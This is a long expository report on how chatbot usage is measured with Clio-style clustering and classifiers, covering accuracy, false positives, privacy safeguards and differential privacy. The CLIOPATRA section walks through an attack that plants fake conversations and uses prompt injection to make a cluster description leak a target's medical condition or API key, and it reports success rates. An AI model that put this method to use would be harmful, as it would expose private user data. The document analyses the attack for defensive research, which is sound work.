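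Figures from fixed categories are comparable only if the definitions and the counting method stay the same. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and labelled each conversation by the majority of its messages. By this method, Expressing grew to about a fifth of conversations in each country. When one of the two researchers read 400 of the Expressing conversations, nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task. OpenAI's classifier would label those requests Asking or Doing, so the two studies' figures for Expressing should not be compared directly.

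Percentages also depend on how many labels are allowed. OpenAI assigns one O\*NET activity to each message. *AI in the Enterprise*, the study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, allowed several per conversation and found an average of 1.68 activities for what users wanted and 3.26 for what the chatbot did. The two companies' percentages therefore do not measure the same thing, even though both use the same list of 332 activities.

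Adding a category that clustering has revealed makes later months no longer comparable with earlier ones. If OpenAI introduced a category for religion next month, messages now under "Specific Info" or "How-To Advice" would be counted there instead, and both categories would appear to decline. Relabelling the earlier months would fix this, but only if the provider still has a representative sample of the old messages.

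## How accurate the clusters and percentages are

A percentage from either method is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on far more material than the 149 conversations used to check OpenAI's classifiers, and the results were good. But nearly all of those tests were about conversation topics, and researchers now use Clio to study much more than topics.

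### Reading a sample by hand

A small number of Anthropic employees are allowed to read conversations for limited purposes, such as auditing safety systems, so the company could check Clio's output against the originals. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries of them. Half were chosen at random from the free and Pro plans, and the other half were conversations whose last turn had triggered Anthropic's automated safety checks.

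The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the sample was flagged conversations and half was ordinary ones, a mix quite unlike real traffic. Accuracy was 98% for the flagged conversations and 93% for the ordinary ones. Because the sample had only 100 ordinary conversations, the true accuracy for that group could reasonably be from about 86% to 97%.

The main failures occurred in long conversations on several topics. The summary left out some of the user's requests, and if one request was harmful, Claude typically kept that one. About one conversation in ten covered several topics, so this could skew the counts. For example, someone who spends an hour on a budget spreadsheet and then asks how to read a partner's messages may well be counted only under the second request.

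Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments in 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, though many of these were close to its topic, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from ordinary conversations and 96% of those from flagged ones. The inaccurate titles for flagged clusters were usually too vague about the kind of harm. The broader categories one level above the clusters had accurate titles in 97% of cases.

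The 3% error rate covers only conversations wrongly included in a cluster. The review did not measure how many conversations belonged in a cluster but were placed elsewhere, which matters more for estimating how common a use is. If Clio split requests for wedding speeches evenly across three clusters, all three could pass the review without an error, but each would show only a third of the real demand.

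Claude and the reviewers also scored the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the two sets of scores had a high rank correlation of 0.84. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so a model that scored every conversation one point too high would still rank them almost perfectly. The result supports using the scores to compare conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues intended, but not to count how many are harmful.

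### Recovering known topics

Checking one stage at a time can miss errors that build up from one stage to the next. To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues needed conversations whose topics they already knew, so they had Claude write 19,476 of them. They listed 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude divided each into narrower subjects, wrote opening messages in varying lengths, tones and languages, then continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user.

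Clio summarized and clustered test conversations from 20 categories without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of them. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Across 15 languages, accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, so summarizing everything in English seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude was evasive when writing and summarizing these conversations, and they note that some categories overlapped. Of these problems, only evasive summaries would be a fault in Clio rather than in the test, and the 84% figure doesn't show how much each problem lowered accuracy.

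Synthetic conversations are also tidier than real ones. Each one in this test began from a single topic, and the same model family wrote and read them. Real users change the subject, paste in parts of log files and make jokes, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that summaries can miss sarcasm, slang and recent news. The categories averaged almost a thousand conversations each, so the test doesn't show how accurate the system is on a use that appears in one of every 10,000 conversations.

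Having the right list of categories also made the task easier. When Clio had to create its own top-level categories, most of the groups were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as preliminary and in need of further checks before anyone bases a decision on it. They also say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

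### Questions that produce their own answers

What people talk about is easier to identify than how Claude behaved or how the user felt. Anthropic warned the outside groups that used Clio in 2026 not to cite the 2024 accuracy figures to support clusters about model behaviour or users' emotions, because the original paper never validated such judgments. It published this guidance in August 2026.

Clusters and percentages can mislead when the researcher's question demands an answer for every conversation. If a researcher asks for a criticism of each one, Claude will find one even where it behaved well, and will state it plainly however small it is. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude may conclude that a user who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Across 250,000 conversations, a question like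 that would produce cluster titles and percentages that look just like sound ones.

When researchers ask Claude to identify a fault in conversations, the output looks like a rate of harm, but Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from it. Researchers can let Claude answer "n/a", or use a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations and cluster only those.

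Cluster descriptions also exaggerate harm. The naming prompt includes the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which makes sense in a tool meant to find abuse. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to characterize harm. It may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence". Titles tend to reflect the most concerning conversations in a cluster, so a reader who takes the cluster's size as the amount of severe behaviour will mostly be counting mild behaviour.

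Cluster sizes also change from run to run, so Anthropic advises researchers to use a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use clusters to see what each category contains. This advice applies to Anthropic's own publications too, so the percentages attached to clusters in the 2024 paper are better read as rough sizes.

A badly worded question is easy to fix when someone can compare the answers with the conversations. Teams at Anthropic revise their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They could only test their questions on WildChat, and some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude data.

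For example, suppose the question is "Did the user accept the assistant's first answer?" In WildChat, where many people want a story or an image prompt, a user who leaves after one reply has probably accepted it. On Claude.ai, a programmer who leaves after one reply may have run the code, seen it fail and gone elsewhere. The label "accepted" would be mostly right for WildChat but often wrong for Claude.ai, and readers couldn't tell this from the percentages.

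Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. The staff who reviewed the results couldn't confirm this because they saw the cluster descriptions but not the conversations. They would probably have missed a wording error that produced misleading but plausible descriptions.

### False alarms and rare behaviour

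Classifiers make mistakes too, and the effect of those mistakes depends on how common the behaviour is. The share that a classifier reports is

$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the true share. The sensitivity $s$ is the fraction of real cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the fraction of all other conversations that it flags by mistake. Suppose that the true share is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would flag these:

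| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 90 |
| Everything else | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The classifier reports a share of about 1.1%, eleven times the true share of 0.1%, and only 8% of the conversations it flags are real cases. It still classifies about 99% of all conversations correctly, so an accuracy figure alone is almost useless for a use this rare. The same classifier would do well on a common use, reporting 27.7% if the true share were 30%.

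False positives also make trends hard to interpret. If the real cases doubled to 0.2%, the reported share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. If instead only the false-positive rate rose, from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because users had started discussing a new topic that the classifier mislabels, the reported share would reach 1.19%. An analyst who saw only the percentages could not tell which had happened.

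*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem when it estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Pinterest tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, because when the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the flagged posts are flagged wrongly. When the measured share jumps, Pinterest treats the rise as suspect until it has relabelled the same posts and experts have reviewed the ones that moved the figure most.

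Chatbot providers publish figures low enough for false positives to distort them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. At that level, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would raise about as many false alarms as there are real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. But it gives no false-positive rate, so readers cannot work out how far off the estimate might be.

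### Correcting the figure, and who reads the chats

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can turn the formula round:

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this correction turns the reported 1.089% back into 0.1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. They estimate the error rates from a calibration sample, a set of cases that both people and the model have labelled.

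The method treats the human label as correct, but human labels are less reliable for some subjects. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

For rare behaviour, the correction also requires knowing the false-positive rate very precisely. In the example, where the rate is 1%, an analyst who assumed 0.9% would get a corrected share of 0.21%, double the true share. Assuming 1.1% would give a negative share.

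A modest calibration sample is enough for common categories. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 labelled examples bring the range of uncertainty below ten percentage points. A range that wide is too imprecise for a share of 0.1%. By their variance formula, it would take about 190,000 labelled conversations, nearly all harmless, to place the share in the example between 0.05% and 0.15% with 95% confidence. Reading 15,000 randomly chosen conversations, without a classifier, would achieve the same precision. Both methods require reading many private conversations, which conflicts with the aim of preserving privacy.

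Checking only flagged conversations means reading far fewer. In the example, about 170 would be enough to estimate the fraction that are real cases to within half its value. But these are the conversations most likely to involve a crisis or a crime, and reading them would not uncover the cases the classifier missed.

Dobi and colleagues sample risky posts more often and give each one less weight, so a post ten times as likely to be drawn gets a tenth of the weight. They estimate the error rates on a subsample drawn in the same way. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, and in the example it is more than nine tenths of that share. A chatbot provider could copy the design, but most chats were never meant for another person to read, whereas Pinterest's reviewers look at posts that other people have already seen.

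A provider could instead measure its classifier's error rates on public or volunteered conversations and use them to correct figures from private ones, provided that the error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a different mix of cases if the classifier's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this condition can fail badly. In that study, language models graded answers to exam questions. Each grader's score was its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with another's. In one comparison of two models, applying the same error rates to both made the more accurate model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Error rates measured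 on WildChat are therefore a weak basis for correcting figures about Claude.ai.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the severity. To check these ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations that users had submitted as feedback, using the same seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers oversampled severe cases, which would otherwise have been too rare to test.

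In the study, Opus rated 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, after a cheaper model had screened out all but 7.35% of them. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the remaining conversations as severe, those mistakes could account for nearly all of the 0.076%. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule out a 1% error rate. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would require testing about 300 harmless conversations from the remaining group and finding no false alarms.

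By contrast, the screening step lowers the estimate, because it discards about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues measured that loss on 5,000 feedback conversations. The screener let through 21.6% of them, about three times the share in ordinary traffic, so volunteered conversations clearly differ from the ordinary traffic the study set out to measure.

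## How well summaries and size limits protect users

Most of Clio's output is sentences that a model has written from summaries of private conversations, and these, unlike percentages, can contain people's names. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy and k-anonymity, which requires each person in a dataset to look the same as at least k − 1 others, but found it difficult to apply formal guarantees to this kind of text. They instead layered four safeguards and measured how much private information got through.

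### The four layers

The first safeguard is an instruction in Clio's summary prompt to leave out names, locations, contact details and other proper nouns. A summary of a conversation with Ingrid Holm, the invented island vet, could leave out all of these and still read "the user wants help telling staff that a veterinary practice is for sale because of the owner's Parkinson's disease", which would be enough for her neighbours to identify her.

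The second is the aggregation threshold, which excludes small clusters from the results because, as Anthropic explains, rare topics might be specific to individuals. Holm's conversation can therefore appear only in a larger cluster, perhaps one about small-business owners preparing to sell.

Next, the model that writes the cluster's title and description receives its own instruction to omit private information. Only one of the 50 summaries it reads mentions Parkinson's disease, so the model is unlikely to include it. In ordinary use, this probably protects Holm more than the first instruction does.

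Finally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet audits every cluster's title and description and scores the cluster from 1 to 5. Clio drops clusters that score 1 or 2.

| Score | What the text gives away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group | A named person has launched a line of cheese |
| 2 | A specific organization or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A few thousand possible people | An invitation to visit the writer in Springfield, Ohio |
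| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | The difference between lists and sets in Python |

The scale measures whether a text points to someone, not how damaging the text would be if it did. In the auditor's instructions, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because it could apply to many people. Questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris also score 5 because both are public figures. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues expect the safeguards to hide some legitimate clusters about public figures and organizations.

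Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that staff have no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research. Safety investigations use a different version without the threshold or the audit, and authorized staff can trace its results to accounts.

### Anthropic's own test

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages. A score of 1 or 2 counts as containing private information, and about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored in that range. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower, so the audit had no clusters to remove.

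This is a good result, but it depends on the accuracy of the auditor, which is itself a model. The team tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions. They took 607 from a real Clio run and made the other 630 by inserting fictional names, addresses and similar details into real descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of them correctly.

The auditor's 2% error rate is larger than the 1.5% of summaries it flagged as containing private details. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless summaries, about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. If it missed private details instead, the true figure would be higher than 1.5%. The check also used only cluster descriptions, so it does not show how well the auditor judges raw conversations or single summaries.

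The test that found no private information in cluster descriptions covered few clusters. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in Anthropic's cost estimate, the test's 5,000 conversations would make about 50 clusters, and the true rate of private information could still be as high as about 6%. The paper's list of runs instead gives 25,000 conversations for this test, which would mean about 250 clusters and an upper limit of about 1.2%. A full run can have thousands of clusters, so a rate too low for this test to detect could still expose some people.

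Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that the layers might fail together. Three layers that each miss 10% of private details would let through 0.1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same details. Claude models write the summaries, write the descriptions and audit them, so the layers could plausibly miss the same details.

### When descriptions quote people

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, January 2026), an outside test, measured what happens when a system similar to Clio copies users' words. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" in about 60% of them. A canary is a made-up email address, phone number, street address or unusual phrase. Nobody would write one by chance, so any that appear in the output must have leaked from a conversation.

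Mehta grouped the conversations into 54 clusters with k-means and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had a description that leaked at least one. That is 96% of those clusters but only 2.8% of the canaries (51 of 1,835), because each description quoted very little. The low share of canaries leaked would not reduce the harm to a person whose email address appeared next to a question about anxiety medication.

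Mehta then withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching rules to blank out email addresses, phone numbers and postcodes. No canaries remained in the output. However, the rules also covered the canaries' formats, and a real system could not know the format of every secret in advance. Mehta did not test the two measures separately, but the size limit is very unlikely to have removed every canary alone, because a large cluster's description can quote an email address as easily as a small one's.

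The size limit cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters contained about 7% of the canaries, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. Most of the lost detail therefore concerned unusual topics.

Clio's models are told to paraphrase and generalize, so the 96% figure does not apply to Clio. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so a description that mentioned "a vet on a small island with Parkinson's disease" would have passed.

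### An attack with planted conversations

Neither test involved anyone trying to defeat the safeguards. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built an attack to do this in *CLIOPATRA*. They released the paper in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has since accepted it. They attacked their own copy of Clio and targeted artificial medical conversations.

The attack exploits the size limit meant to protect Holm. Clio normally hides her illness because her cluster contains many people who do not share it. An attacker who already knows something about her can use fake accounts to plant conversations similar enough to hers to land in the same cluster. The cluster then meets the minimum size even though Holm may be the only real person in it. The planted conversations also contain text meant to make Clio's models include her details in the cluster's description,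 a technique known as prompt injection. The attacker then only has to find that description in the output.

In the main experiment, the researchers hid one artificial medical conversation among 1,000 from WildChat, and repeated this for 100 patients. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had to name the disease from a known list. The minimum cluster size was 50. In the cautious version of the attack, the attacker answered only after finding a matching description.

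| Models running the copy of Clio | Summaries that kept the disease | Cases in which the attacker answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 51% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 39% | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 49% | 17% | 100% |

The paper reports that an attacker can extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, with nearly 100% of the answers correct, but this result is for Qwen. Anthropic designed Clio's prompts for Claude, and with Claude models the attacker answered in 17 cases out of 100. Someone guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone would have got about four of those 17 right. The attacker got all 17 right and, just as important, knew which cases those were.

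The second column of the table shows which details remained after the first safeguard, before any planted text had an effect. Claude Haiku 3 kept the disease in about half of its summaries and the patient's gender in 53%. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 1.5%, because a summary about a man with lung cancer would not let a stranger identify him, and the auditor would probably score it 5.

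The same reasoning explains why the audit failed. Annamalai and colleagues gave the auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted the disease. It scored none of them 1 or 2, and scored more than half of them 5. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information. That is a fair assessment under its instructions, because the auditor checks whether a reader could work out who the person is. But the attacker already has a particular person in mind and needs only the missing fact.

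Clio's prompts never promised to hide diseases, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic claims to preserve privacy in a much broader sense than the short list in those prompts. They also wrote 100 programming requests, each containing a company's name and an API key, the password-like code that lets a program use a paid service. With Claude models, an attacker who knew the company's name and the type of app recovered the key in 56 cases. The requests included an instruction that the key appear exactly as written, which probably helped it remain in the summary.

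### How the attack fares in larger samples

The attack became much less successful as the number of real conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of cases in which the attacker got an answer fell as follows:

| Real conversations in the run | Cases in which the attacker answered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

In a larger sample, the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. Anthropic's pilot studies used about 250,000 conversations each, so the rate in those studies might well be below 2%. But the answers were still all correct at 100,000 conversations. Annamalai and colleagues do not accept a low average as reassurance, because a privacy measure that protects 98 people and reliably exposes two others has still failed those two.

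Their experiment also made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because the target's conversation was always in the sample. Suppose a real study samples one conversation in 400. An attacker can plant more conversations to make up for those left out, but cannot get the target's conversation selected. If Holm mentioned her illness in one conversation, it has a 0.25% chance of being in the sample. Multiplied by the 2% success rate, that gives the attacker about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If she discussed it in 20 conversations, the chance that the sample includes at least one rises to about 5%, so frequent users are at greater risk.

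Planting more conversations also works against the attacker, because it makes the target's summary less likely to reach the model that writes the cluster's description. With 1,000 planted conversations in the cluster, the target's summary would have only about a 5% chance of being among the 50 given to that model.

### The Imperial College audit

In August 2026, Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers, so anyone can now search them for clues about users. Before the release, it wrote a privacy threat model, which set out who might attack the data, what they would know and what would count as success. It then asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies the limits of anonymization, to try to break the protections.

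The threat model takes its imagined attacker from the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. Anthropic adds that this person has the most capable AI models and knows how Clio works. The attacker may be trying to do any of the following:

- link a named person to their use of Claude, for instance to a conversation about bankruptcy
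- learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a medical condition
- learn something about the members of a small, recognizable group, such as a local congregation
- connect an organization with something it has not made public, such as a planned product

An attack can succeed by narrowing a cluster to a small group of real people, even if it doesn't single out one person. Anthropic sets no fixed size for that group because it considers narrowing a cluster about ending a romantic relationship to twenty people much worse than doing the same with a cluster about swimming.

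The Imperial group had two weeks to work with the clusters, the threat model and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. According to Anthropic, the group did not reidentify anyone or find any violation of the threat model. It did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project. Many unrelated people had used the tool, and the cluster's description included distinctive phrases from it.

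Anthropic does not count this as a breach because it did not link the tool to any identifiable person or organization. A private company's internal tool could show up in the same way, though that is unlikely in data that excludes business customers. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and test future releases with the Imperial group's method.

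The audit is good evidence that a skilled outsider would struggle to identify anyone from these particular clusters. Removing names from individual records protects people far less. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, reidentified participants from the interview transcripts in a different Anthropic release. Unlike a cluster description, which mixes details from many people, a transcript keeps one person's details together.

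However, the Imperial group received finished clusters from conversations held in April and May. They could not plant conversations of their own, so their result does not test the attack in CLIOPATRA. Anthropic's staff had also read every cluster before sharing it, and had edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

### Is planting conversations realistic?

Anthropic considers planted conversations in its threat model and judges them possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a tight enough cluster, and get past both the automated audit and human reviewers.

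Annamalai and colleagues respond that wider access and publication make an attack more likely. When only employees could see the clusters, an outsider needed an insider to pass on the relevant description, but an attacker can read public clusters directly. They cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as evidence that malicious actors already use Claude on a large scale. Its cases involve suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and systems for monitoring dissidents. Such actors might consider one person's medical history worth much effort, although the report does not make the attack any easier to carry out.

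Some of Anthropic's obstacles to an attack are weaker than they seem. An attacker could reasonably guess that a study will ask what task the user wanted done, since so many studies do. The automated audit detected nothing in the experiments. Human reviewers would probably notice a description of a single patient, but Annamalai and colleagues also built a version of the attack that produces innocent-looking descriptions. With Claude models and five known symptoms, this version worked in 25% of cases, compared with 26% for the original. About 15% of its descriptions still mentioned an age, gender or symptom. The paper reports no trial with human reviewers.

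Random sampling and keeping the sampling period secret protect users much better. Anthropic has the stronger argument for a single unannounced study of one random sample. That argument would weaken if Anthropic began publishing studies on a regular schedule, because an attacker could then keep planting conversations and wait for them to be sampled.

The two sides also disagree about what an attacker knows. Anthropic assumes an attacker has only information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain. Annamalai and colleagues also allow for knowledge gained in person or through mutual friends. A former partner or a colleague may well know someone's age and one or two symptoms, and may be more interested than a stranger in learning the rest.

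Ted, a privacy consultant who blogs under that name, pointed out in *Research highlight* that researchers have known for decades that planted records can defeat minimum group sizes. He criticized Anthropic's 2024 paper for overlooking this possibility, but conceded that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. He wrote this in March 2026, five months before Anthropic released the pilot's clusters, so that reason no longer applies.

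### Working out a hidden number

Readers of a published table can sometimes work out a number that the threshold was supposed to hide. In Anthropic's example, a study rates the user's frustration as low, medium or high in each conversation in a cluster of 100. It reports 70% low and 29% medium, and hides the high category because it is too small. Every conversation must have one of the three ratings, so exactly one was rated high.

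A reader can work out the size of a hidden category by subtraction only when the categories cover every conversation and just one of them is hidden. With two hidden categories, the reader learns only their sum. A publisher can therefore hide a second category or round the figures, but either measure makes the table less useful to honest readers.

Anthropic does not treat a recovered count as a harm in itself. Knowing that one unnamed person was very frustrated hurts nobody. The danger comes from combining several tables. Suppose a study sorts a cluster of 60 conversations about keeping a rare breed of goat by language (English or Welsh) and by whether the user mentions debt. It reports that 59 conversations were in English, 59 did not mention debt, and 59 met both conditions. By subtraction, the one conversation in Welsh is also the one that mentions debt. If only a few Welsh speakers keep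 that breed, their neighbours now have a short list of people who may be in financial trouble.

Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use fake accounts to push a small group past the 100-user minimum in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, then subtract the fake users. They did not try this. It would be harder than they imply, because the minimum applied to people whose jobs an outside vendor had found in public sources, and a fake account would have no job listed there. They accept that OpenAI's fixed labels leave less room for attack than Clio's free text, since a label cannot include someone's diagnosis.

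### Harm to a whole group

All the safeguards described so far are meant to keep individuals from being recognized. A finding can still expose or stigmatize a community, even if nobody can tell which members it describes. Tamkin and colleagues list this risk to group privacy among those that Clio might not prevent.

Suppose a study finds that speakers of a minority language ask unusually often how to avoid immigration checks. The cluster might include thousands of people and score 5 on the privacy scale. Officials could still use the finding to justify stopping anyone who speaks the language, including people who have never used a chatbot. Raising the minimum cluster size would not help, because a finding based on more people is more convincing.

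Anthropic treats facts about small groups differently from facts about large populations. It counts a sensitive fact about one local congregation as a privacy harm, since outsiders know who belongs to it. It does not count the finding that some Claude users are looking for work, because that could be true of millions of people and reveals nothing about any one of them. The research is also meant to find patterns in large groups. Tamkin and colleagues found, for example, that conversations in Japanese and Chinese are more likely to discuss elder care. That finding has the same form as the immigration example and differs only in being harmless.

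Mehta adds that published clusters can change people's behaviour even when no one is identified. Someone who sees a cluster about domestic violence or immigration problems may decide not to ask a chatbot for help with either.

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of geographic analysis among its protections against misuse. Anthropic has since published separate figures for American conversations in its study of the 2026 midterms. Under its threat model, the people who design and approve each study are responsible for group privacy and have to judge in advance which findings could be used against the people described in them.

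## Analysis with mathematical privacy guarantees

Clio's safeguards depend on the models that carry them out, so Anthropic can test how often they fail but cannot prove an upper limit. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise to a calculation, which provably limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result. The limit holds even against someone who already knows everything else in the dataset or planted most of it.

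### The definition

Suppose there are two copies of a dataset, and the only difference is that one includes Ingrid Holm's conversation about selling her veterinary practice. An analysis is differentially private if every possible result is about equally likely with either copy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, write the condition in *URANIA* as

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

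Here $M$ is the analysis, including its noise, and $x$ and $x'$ are any two datasets that differ by one record. $E$ is any set of results, such as all reports that mention Parkinson's disease. The condition must also hold when $x$ and $x'$ are swapped.

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result. At $\varepsilon=1$, ignoring delta, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely with Holm's conversation as without it. If a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that her conversation is in the data, the published results can raise that to at most 73%. At $\varepsilon=5$ the limit is 99.3%, so a large epsilon guarantees little privacy, although the actual leak may be far smaller than the limit.

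Delta ($\delta$) allows for rare exceptions. Suppose only Holm mentioned Parkinson's disease, so no report could contain the word without her conversation. The first term on the right is then zero, so the chance that the report contains the word is at most $\delta$. Analysts choose a tiny value for $\delta$, such as one in 100,000.

### A worked example

The simplest private analysis is a count with Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero and is as likely to be negative as positive. Its typical size depends on a scale, $b$. As Razeghi (2026) sets out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, the analyst needs

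$$b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the count. If each person contributes at most one conversation, $\varepsilon=1$ requires a scale of 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.4. If each person may contribute 20 conversations, the scale must be 20, and the standard deviation is about 28.

| True number of conversations | Range of 95% of published figures, scale 1 | Range of 95% of published figures, scale 20 |
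|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 to 53 | −10 to 110 |
| 5,000 | 4,997 to 5,003 | 4,940 to 5,060 |

Noise with a scale of 20 can be larger than a count of 50, but it changes a count of 5,000 by little more than 1%. The noise depends on how much one person can contribute to the count, not on the size of the group, so strong privacy reduces accuracy much less in large groups.

A provider could keep the noise scale at 1 by counting only one conversation per person. But this would discard 19 of every 20 conversations from its heaviest users, and the figures would no longer describe total use. Raising the limit on conversations per person reduces this bias but adds noise.

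### Protecting a conversation or a person

The guarantee covers whatever the analyst defines as one record. If a record is one conversation and Holm discussed her illness in 20 conversations, removing her from the data means applying the inequality 20 times. With $\varepsilon=1$ for each conversation, the factor for Holm as a person is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is too large to give her meaningful protection.

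To protect each user, a system must cap that user's total contribution. Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, starts with a fixed list of concepts built from public or separate data. Each text gets a total weight of at most 1, split among a few concepts. The system adds up each user's weights and scales them down if they exceed the cap, so the noise needed doesn't depend on how much anyone wrote. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews with a cap of 1, the versions that added noise to every concept's total still captured nearly all of the weight in the true top ten. Heavy chatbot users may well contribute many more texts than reviewers do, and the cap would then discard more of the data.

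### How Urania works

Liu and colleagues built Urania to describe clusters of conversations as Clio does, but with a formal privacy guarantee. It begins much like Clio. A language model summarizes each conversation in up to 20 words, and the embedding model that Clio uses turns each summary into a list of numbers.

Urania then runs a version of k-means that adds noise when placing the cluster centres, so that no single conversation can noticeably move a centre. This version outputs only the centres, because listing each conversation's cluster would reveal who was in the data. Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre internally, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.

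For the remaining clusters, the model uses the summaries of a sample of conversations to choose up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. The model then writes a title and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

The last step needs no noise because it uses only results that are already private. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) explain that no later use of such results can weaken the privacy guarantee. The model that writes the description never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so instructions planted in one conversation cannot make it repeat another user's conversation. A planted conversation can at most add one to the counts of five keywords.

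The list of keywords also has to be safe to use, since a name or a rare disease on it could give someone away. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of building it:

| Method | Source of the keywords |
|---|---|
| Word frequency | Words that are common in one conversation but rare in the others |
| Language model | Three to five keywords that a model suggests for each conversation |
| Public data | A list that a model builds from WildChat, without using the private conversations |
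| Hybrid | The public list, plus words from the private conversations where a model finds them necessary |

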